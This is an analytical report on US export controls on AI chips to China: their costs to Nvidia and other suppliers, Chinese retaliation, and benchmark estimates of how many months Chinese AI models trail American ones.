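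Brookings also thinks Beijing is protecting its own chip industry, and compares this with how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic card payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, grew. No American export control was involved in that case, which suggests that Beijing might eventually have squeezed out Nvidia anyway. But Beijing did not stop Chinese companies from buying hundreds of thousands of H20s in 2024, so the controls at least seem to have pushed Nvidia out sooner.

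Brookings's claim that Chinese AI companies don't need American chips is weaker, since Brookings itself says they would be "delighted" to have more American compute. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. These were not orders, and buyers often ask for more than they want when a product is scarce. The average price was also under $12,000, so most of the cards can't have been top AI chips. Still, the Chinese government, rather than Chinese companies, seems to be turning Nvidia away.

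Nobody knows whether Beijing would also refuse Blackwell chips, because Washington has never offered them.

### Does a lost sale cost Nvidia anything?

If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip it can't sell to China goes to another buyer. Nvidia then loses only the difference in profit between the two sales, which may be close to zero.

Good evidence suggests that Nvidia has been in this position. In November 2025, it told investors that "the clouds are sold out" (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). In August 2026, it forecast 70% revenue growth for its next financial year while warning of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. Huang said that without supply limits, growth "would be a lot higher". In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

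Selling an H200 to China may even be worse for Nvidia than selling it elsewhere. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass on to customers any of the 25% tariff on licensed H200s. Suppose an H200 sells for $100 and earns Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75%. If the tariff applies to the full price, the profit is:

- sold to China: 100 − 25 − 25 = $50
- sold elsewhere at the same price, without the tariff: 100 − 25 = $75

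While supply is short, each H200 that goes to China instead of another customer would therefore cost Nvidia $25.

The argument doesn't work for chips with little demand outside China. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China in mid-2025, but that was little compared with the stock it had written off. Nvidia took a write-off even on the H200, which sells worldwide, once demand for it fell.

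It would also fail if the supply shortage ended. Nvidia warns that its customers may lack the land, power or money to build data centres. If they bought chips more slowly than Nvidia could supply them, Chinese buyers would become valuable again. Nvidia would then be in a difficult position because of its commitments to buy from suppliers, which rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

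The same commitments show that supply is fixed only in the short run. Given a year or two, Nvidia can reserve more factory capacity for expected customers. If it had expected large Chinese sales in 2027, it might have ordered more chips, and those sales would have added to its sales elsewhere instead of replacing them. So the $27 billion estimate probably overstates Nvidia's loss for the year to January 2026, but the loss should grow the longer China stays closed.

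### Scale, research and software habits

ITIF makes the industry's main long-run argument, that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive technology firms, which need worldwide sales to pay for their next products. If American firms lose the Chinese market, ITIF argues, they will have less to spend on research, while Chinese rivals gain customers and catch up.

Nvidia's accounts so far don't support the argument that losing Chinese customers leads to cuts in research. The company spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the first half of its 2027 financial year, up 62% from a year earlier. Over the same six months it spent $39.8 billion, about three times as much, buying back its own shares. Losing Chinese customers has not forced a company with that much spare cash to cut research. The argument is more plausible for AMD and the toolmakers, which have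 smaller profits, and could become more plausible for Nvidia if the AI boom ended.

The danger from stronger competitors is harder to dismiss. Castellano argues that the controls give Huawei and Cambricon the customers that subsidies could not. In his firm's scenario, Chinese companies ship 9 or 10 million AI chips a year by 2030, compared with the 2.12 million high-end chips that DIGITIMES forecast for 2026. He accepts that limited manufacturing capacity and the difficulty of switching from Nvidia's CUDA software could prevent this. Chinese chipmakers already sell nearly all they can make, so for now manufacturing capacity limits their sales more than demand does.

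American chipmakers could also lose sales outside China if popular AI models are designed for Chinese chips. Nvidia says that openly released models promote the use of its chips, but warns investors that demand could fall if these models run mainly on competitors' hardware. Many of the most popular open models are Chinese, and DeepSeek has already adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips. If Chinese developers start to design for Ascend first, a company in Brazil or Indonesia that wants to run their models might have a reason to buy from Huawei. This is mostly a risk for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

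American chip firms have grown extraordinarily fast under the controls, which is the usual reply to the industry's case. That growth disproves any claim that the controls crippled them, but it doesn't show that the controls cost them nothing. Nvidia could double its revenue and still be smaller than it would have been with unrestricted access to China.

### Business held up since November 2026

The rule on remote access has spread the cost to sales outside China. Nvidia halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

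EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reports that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025. That is almost half of the company's revenue, but it is a poor measure of how much is at risk, because companies often invoice through a subsidiary in one country for goods that go to another.

The $11 billion or more of 2026 trade that SemiAnalysis found in public statistics gives a better sense of scale. If that trade stopped and the chips found no other buyers, the loss would be under $3 billion a quarter. That is less than the 3% margin of error on Nvidia's $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January 2027. But the $11 billion excludes servers that stay in Malaysia for Chinese companies to rent. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips alone would cost about $1.8 billion at $400,000 per eight-chip server.

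Nvidia published that forecast on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, so it isn't evidence that the rule will cost little. If supply is still short, Nvidia can probably redirect most of the chips to other countries, but a local data-centre company that has already built a site for a Chinese customer can't easily move it.

### What happened to other American suppliers

Nvidia is an unusual company, so its results are a poor guide to what controls do to ordinary suppliers. The best-known econometric study is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a New York Fed staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024). It looked at American firms whose Chinese customers the US government had placed under export controls, and used data on who supplies whom to compare them with other American firms before and after the restrictions.

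Affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of about 2.5% relative to what the market's movements would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million per supplier on average and $130 billion in total. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people and received less bank lending. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones not under controls, but the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries.

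The supply argument may not apply to every firm. Nvidia can replace a Chinese customer because others are waiting for its chips, but a firm that makes an ordinary component may have no other buyers waiting.

The $130 billion reflects how investors changed their view of all the firms' future profits, not a sum the firms paid or failed to earn in a year. Investors may have been wrong. After they sold Nvidia's shares over DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's revenue rose sharply. The study also covers restrictions on particular Chinese companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the nationwide rules on AI chips.

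### Chinese retaliation

In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips after a security review. Micron said the ban put at risk about half of its sales to companies based in China and Hong Kong, or more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. Relative to company size, that is more than AMD expected to lose from the American controls themselves.

China has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. It began requiring export licences for them in 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its ban on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on both would cut American GDP by $3.4 billion. China suspended its ban in November 2025 as part of a truce with the United States.

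China also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, and announced in September 2025 that it had preliminarily found a violation.

The timing makes it fairly clear that the metals ban was a response to chip controls. Other cases are harder to classify. China's first restrictions on rare earths in April 2025 answered American tariffs, so they should not be counted as a cost of the chip controls. But in October 2025 China announced much wider restrictions on rare earths, less than two weeks after BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. If China had carried out its threat, much of the cost would have fallen on carmakers and other manufacturers that had never sold chips to China.

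## How far behind Chinese AI is

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. US government tests of other Chinese models that year showed lags of six to eight months. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a lag depends on the tests, the models compared, and how scores are converted into months.

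### Turning scores into months

The simplest method is to compare when open and closed models reached the same score. For each major open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and measures the lag between the two releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days at release. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because no open model had overtaken Kimi. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, and the lag to that date was 52 days.

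The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimates each model's ability before comparing dates. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

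Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index. New models arrive in jumps and rarely have identical scores, so scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag: compare a Chinese model with the US model scoring just above it, compare it with the one scoring just below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' scores. The choice makes a large difference to the estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index.

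- Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly more, 153.5, in November 2025. That gives a lag of five months.
- GPT-5 scored slightly less, 150.0, in August 2025. That gives more than eight months.
- GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 in March 2026, 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the gap is worth 6.1 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 5 months.

Raschka's method is the first of these, so it tends to give short lags. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, a width equal to about nine months of progress at the frontier. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means little.

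### The trend since 2023

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap seems to have narrowed since late 2024. Raschka puts the lag at release at 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind in hacking ability, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind.

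How much the lag has changed depends heavily on the starting point. A chart by yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest one month later, when DeepSeek released R1. Since DeepSeek built R1 on V3, teaching the model to reason could have closed much of the gap by itself. A trend that starts with V3 shows China catching up quickly, but that progress may disappear if the trend starts with R1 instead.

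Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are also ambiguous. It reported in May that open models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January, compared with the earlier figure of seven. But the average gap in scores was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

### Why the measures disagree

GLM-5.2 is a useful example because several groups tested it. The table draws on work by UK AISI and yaroslavvb, and on CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which also quotes Z.ai's own claim.

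| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long hacking exercises (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

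**Public and private tests.** Chinese models usually do better on public tests than on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. Across 17 benchmarks, the forum post found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

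In October 2026, a change of tests reversed the ranking of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within days. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index, with 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Kimi 46. The gap between the overall leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12.

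Leaked questions may explain only part of that change, because the new version also added difficult scientific work, on which Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Kimi still came first on one of the coding tests. Old tests can also hide a gap by being too easy. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 and the best American models all scored about 95% or higher on three mathematics tests, so those tests could hardly separate them. This is a reason for caution about Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found near parity, with a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

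CAISI may also be biased. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and it announced its 2025 results in a NIST announcement titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The government has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the center's aims. But CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The forum post also reported a similar finding on private tests, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

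**Reliability in long tasks.** A model can be close to the frontier on short questions and still fail at long jobs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

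Small differences in reliability could produce a result like that. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, the chance of finishing would be:

chance of finishing = (chance of passing one step)³²

A model that passes each step 93% of the time would finish about 10% of its attempts, while one that passes 98.7% of the time would finish about 66%. A gap that looks small on short questions can therefore matter a great deal in practice, although real attacks allow second tries and ten attempts are too few to give precise rates.

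Other evidence on long tasks is more favourable to open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. Their limit was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was:

log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

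Mozilla found that the limit for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. But that limit is based on models succeeding half the time, and a business may need a model to succeed almost every time.

**Models held back from release.** Raschka and Epoch AI mostly compare models by release date, but a laboratory may have an ability before it releases a model with it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, then released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June. For that level of ability, a lag based on public releases is about two months too short. In CAISI's tests, holding Mythos back made the most difference in hacking. Mythos scored 57% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. On PortBench, Mythos was only two points ahead of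 GPT-5.5.

Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so nobody can say how much the lag between the best private models differs from the lag between public ones. CAISI also switched off the American companies' outer safeguards when it measured hacking ability. Ordinary users can't do that, so they may see a smaller gap than the tests show.

The lag between open and closed models only approximates the lag between China and the United States, because some American models are open and some Chinese models are closed. By Raschka's count, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, about three months further back than Kimi. China's true lag would be shorter if it had a closed model better than Kimi. This made little difference in April 2026, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the open Kimi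 K2.6.

### Where the best-known Chinese models stand

K3.1 Pro is the strongest Chinese model with good independent results. LongCat-2.0 and GLM-5, which feature in the debate about training on Chinese chips, are well behind it.

| Model | Released | Independent results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | October 2026 | 46 on the new Artificial Analysis index, whose leader scored 58 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | 32 on the same index, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 |
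| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro from June 2025 |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | Near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | November 2026 | Too new for the October ranking |

GLM-5 was therefore about eight months behind when it came out. It and LongCat-2.0 were scored on different tests, so it's unclear which is better. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Raschka's comparison excludes Qwen4-Max because Alibaba has not released its weights. Developers' own results have differed enough from CAISI's that Alibaba's claim needs outside tests before it can count as evidence of a shorter lag.

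### Compute, training runs and spending

The US lead in computing power is much larger than a lag of a few months might suggest. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 large AI computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their combined computing power in March 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. They estimated that their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. CSIS projected a ratio of about three to one for the end of 2025, but it counted chips without adjusting for their performance.

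A country's share of compute also differs from the share its companies can use. A Malaysian data centre that ByteDance rents adds to Malaysia's share, though a Chinese company uses the chips. Smuggled chips may not be counted at all. Chinese companies' share of the compute in use is therefore probably higher than China's share of the clusters.

Estimates of single training runs also show a gap. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for every model except Kimi K3, for which it uses Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate of pre-training alone.

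| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | About 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

Kimi K3 apparently used about as much compute as GPT-4 had more than three years earlier, and about a twentieth as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Compute is also a poor guide to ability. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index (148.2 to 147.4) with about 1/86 of the compute, though it came out more than six months later and could draw on newer methods.

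Spending is similarly lopsided. Caixin Global reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest count. Private investment understates China's spending, because the state and large established companies pay for much of the work there, so comparing companies directly is more useful. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Capital spending at Google's parent, Alphabet, was about $91 billion in 2025 alone, mostly on servers and data centres. This comparison still misses some Chinese compute, because a company that rents chips abroad doesn't record them as its own capital spending.

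### Signs of shortage in China

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have restricted access to their services after popular releases. In February 2026 Z.ai also raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%.

These are signs that demand exceeded supply, which also happens to American cloud companies. A company can run short because its product is unexpectedly popular. The cause of a model's delay can also be unclear. DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Huawei chips could reflect a lack of Nvidia chips, official pressure to use Chinese ones, or both.

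Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute to meet customers' needs. Bloomberg reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, warned at the same event that the gap might be widening. Yan Junjie of MiniMax blamed limited compute for the shortcomings of its M4 model.

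All of them had reasons to talk about a shortage. Blaming one excuses a disappointing model, and it can help persuade investors to pay for more chips or officials to allocate them. Tang's warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same week and had good reason to sound confident. Lin's complaint also fits the estimates of training compute better than a general claim of scarcity would, since a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers has few left for large training runs.

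## What evidence would show that the controls slow Chinese AI

Chinese developers say they are short of chips, and their models trail American ones by some months. Both could be true even if the controls had done nothing, because China might have been short of chips, or behind, anyway. The effect of the controls is a difference:

effect = lag with the controls − lag without them

Suppose Chinese AI lags US AI by seven months. If the lag would have been four months without the controls, the controls added three. If it would have been seven, they had no effect, and if ten, they backfired. Researchers have to estimate what the lag would have been without the controls (the counterfactual) because nobody can observe it.

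### Two arguments that skip the counterfactual

The quality of Chinese models doesn't show how much sooner they would have appeared, or how much better they would have been, if Chinese laboratories had been free to buy H100s. Critics nonetheless often cite that quality as evidence that the controls failed. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), for example, points out that Chinese laboratories trained strong models on chips they could buy legally, such as Nvidia's H20, and concludes that better software can overcome limits on hardware.

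Simple before-and-after comparisons have the same problem. The conference paper *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* reports that AI benchmark performance rose after successive rounds of restrictions on Nvidia's chips. But benchmark scores have risen after almost any date since 2022, in China and elsewhere.

A country's best model is also a poor indicator of a chip shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer products in total and has less room to experiment. Similarly, a country short of chips can give its best laboratory enough of them and let everyone else go without. The shortage would then lead to fewer laboratories near the frontier, fewer experiments and worse service for users before it affected the flagship model.

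Supporters make the opposite mistake when they cite China's lag as evidence that the controls work, because China was years behind in advanced chips before the controls began. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that "export controls are working" (quoted in Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*).

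### What else could explain the lag

Money is an obvious alternative. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, cites reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. Together these give a gap in newly bought compute of:

4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times

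Without the controls, the same spending would have left a fourfold gap. On these figures, China would have been well behind anyway, and the controls made the gap 1.6 times as large. But the controls may also be responsible for some of the fourfold gap in spending, because a company that can't get good chips may spend less on chips.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

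Chinese companies' continued access to foreign chips hides the effect of the controls. They stockpiled chips, and the early rules let them keep buying good ones. CSIS projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, of which about 2.7 million would be models that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market. RAND estimates that the processors Huawei obtained from TSMC through a front company were equivalent to about a million H100s. A Chinese model trained in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what developers could do once such supplies run out.

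Even a rule that works immediately takes years to have its full effect, because companies keep the chips they already own. Suppose a country's compute would double every year, and a new rule halves its purchases from then on:

| Years after the rule | Compute without the rule | Compute with the rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 5 months |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 8 months |
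| 3 | 800 | 450 | 10 months |

The delay is the time the country would have needed to make up the difference at its normal rate of growth. It is less than six months after the first year and later approaches 12 months. Training and testing a model then add several months before anyone outside the company sees a result.

Smuggling raises the question of whether to measure the controls' effect as enforced or the effect they would have if enforced well. The first may be small even if the second is large. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan as using smuggled chips and copied technology to keep its gap with the US to one or two years instead of four or five. These are a commentator's figures, not measurements, but they show how far apart the two effects could be.

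Distillation particularly complicates the evidence because it ties the follower's progress to the leader's. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, against 79.8% for R1, though one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold compute gap. If that is right, American companies could pull further ahead in compute while Chinese models' lag hardly changed.

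### A simple model of the lag

A short formula gives a rough idea of how large an effect to look for. Suppose that the compute behind the best models grows *g*-fold each year, and that a rival has *R* times less than the leader. The rival is then where the leader was *t* years ago, where:

gᵗ = R, so t = ln R ÷ ln g

Epoch AI found that the compute used for the largest training runs outside China grew about 4.2-fold a year from late 2021 to January 2025, so 4 is a reasonable value for *g*. Developers also get more from the same compute over time. If those gains are worth another 2.5-fold a year and both countries share them, *g* is 4 × 2.5 = 10.

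| Compute gap (*R*) | Lag if *g* = 4 | Lag if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 | 15.5 months | 9.3 months |
| 12 | 21.5 months | 13.0 months |

Doubling the gap adds about six months to the lag in one case and just under four in the other, whatever the gap's starting size. Even if strict enforcement doubled the gap from six times to twelve in 2027, as Rhodium Group estimates, the lag would change by less than the uncertainty about a single model. For Kimi K2.6, that uncertainty was about nine months of progress on Epoch AI's index. Averaging over several models would help, but a real effect could still be hard to see. Estimates also differ by index, with scaling01 putting Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on one and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on another.

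The formula also predicts a longer lag than anyone has measured. A sixfold gap should produce a lag of 9 to 15 months, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.2 times if *g* is 4, or 3.8 times if it is 10. Distillation might explain the difference, Chinese developers might use their compute more efficiently, or the benchmarks might overstate their models' capabilities.

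The formula can be badly wrong for individual models. The difference in compute between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 implies a lag of about two to three years, but Kimi K2.5 caught up in little more than six months. Compute sets only a rough limit on quality, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

Finally, the formula gives a backward-looking lag, the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. A policymaker may care more about the forward-looking lag, the time the rival will take to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the rival's rate of growth. scaling01 estimated in the summer of 2026 that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind on the backward-looking measure. If the controls slow China's growth, the forward-looking lag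 lengthens at once and the backward-looking one only gradually. But the forward-looking lag can only be forecast until China catches up.

### Countries don't train models, laboratories do

The value of *R* depends on which countries or companies one compares. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%. Google alone had about 15%, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The table applies the formula to these shares.

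| Comparison | Compute gap | Lag, from *g* = 10 to *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 5 | 8 to 14 months |
| OpenAI and DeepSeek | 5 to 10 | 8 to 20 months |
| Google and DeepSeek | 15 | 14 to 23 months |
| Leading American project and a single Chinese national project | 1.5 to 2 | 2 to 6 months |

The last row is the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2026 and 2027, in which China puts two-thirds of its compute into one project while American compute stays split among competing companies. National controls wouldn't prevent China from concentrating its compute this way, and other Chinese companies would be left with fewer chips.

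Estimates of the national compute ratio also differ. Rhodium's sixfold gap compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts American compute at nine to twelve times Chinese compute. Measuring whether the gap has grown requires using one definition over time, because switching from Rhodium's to AI Frontiers' would look like a large effect of the controls.

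### Four hypotheses and what they predict

People who disagree about the controls tend to hold one of four views about their effect:

- **Binding now.** The controls already hold Chinese developers back. FDD (2025) argues that because Chinese firms use weaker chips, they need more chips, more power and larger data centres for the same result.
- **Binding later.** Stockpiles and smuggling are enough for today's models but won't be for future ones. CSIS thinks this patchwork will fail once a single model needs millions of chips. RAND makes a similar argument, and estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.
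- **No effect.** Money, talent or efficiency determines how fast China progresses, and chip supply hardly matters.
- **Counterproductive.** The controls speed China up, as ITIF (2025) argues they do for its chip industry.

| What to measure | Binding now | Binding later | No effect | Counterproductive | Tested by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest Chinese training runs | Smaller than developers can afford | Keeps up, then falls behind | Depends on spending alone | Small at first, then larger than it would have been | Partly: runs are smaller than American ones, but so is spending |
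| Chip prices | Higher inside China than outside | Difference grows as stockpiles run out | About the same | Higher in China at first, then lower | Partly: smugglers charge markups |
| Prices and limits on access to Chinese models | Lasting price rises and limits | Limits become more common | Similar to American services | Limits ease as Chinese chips become plentiful | Partly: several companies set limits, but after popular launches |
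| Release timing | Delays follow losses of supply | Delays begin with much larger models | No link to the controls | Releases speed up | Weakly: DeepSeek's R2 is one ambiguous case |
| Hardware choice when both kinds are on offer | American chips for important runs | American chips, more strongly as runs grow | Depends on ordinary price and convenience | Chinese chips, increasingly by preference | Partly: Nvidia still preferred, but Beijing restricts the choice |
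| Lag | Grows after each effective tightening | Steady, then grows | Unrelated to the controls | Shrinks | Measured, but not against a counterfactual |

The "binding later" and "no effect" views are the hardest to tell apart at present, because both predict that Chinese models will keep up for now. Someone who believes the controls will bind later can explain away any good Chinese model by saying the real test is still to come. The claim is testable only if it includes a date or a scale at which the controls should bind, such as the first American training run on a million chips.

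The "binding now" and "counterproductive" scenarios can also look alike for a while. Both would start with a chip shortage, and Chinese chipmakers would need years to turn extra demand into extra output.

The most direct evidence is which chips Chinese developers choose, since this shows what they think of the alternatives. Epoch AI predicted that they would keep preferring Western chips for training, when available, for at least the next few years. That has mostly held up. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia after trying to train R2 on Ascend chips. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 could be an exception, but only if the company could have obtained enough Nvidia chips and turned them down.

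### What studies of earlier controls found

Several economists have tried to estimate what would have happened without the controls, using a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how firms under the controls changed with how similar firms outside them changed over the same years. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the controls.

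Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

The restricted firms' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55%, so other suppliers didn't fill the gap left by American ones. But the firms' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of those goods more than quadrupled their patent applications for related technology.

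This is the best evidence for the idea that controls stimulate innovation, but officials chose which products to drop partly by military usefulness and foreign availability, so the two groups may not have been fully alike. More patents also don't mean that the Chinese firms ended up with better products than the ones they could no longer import.

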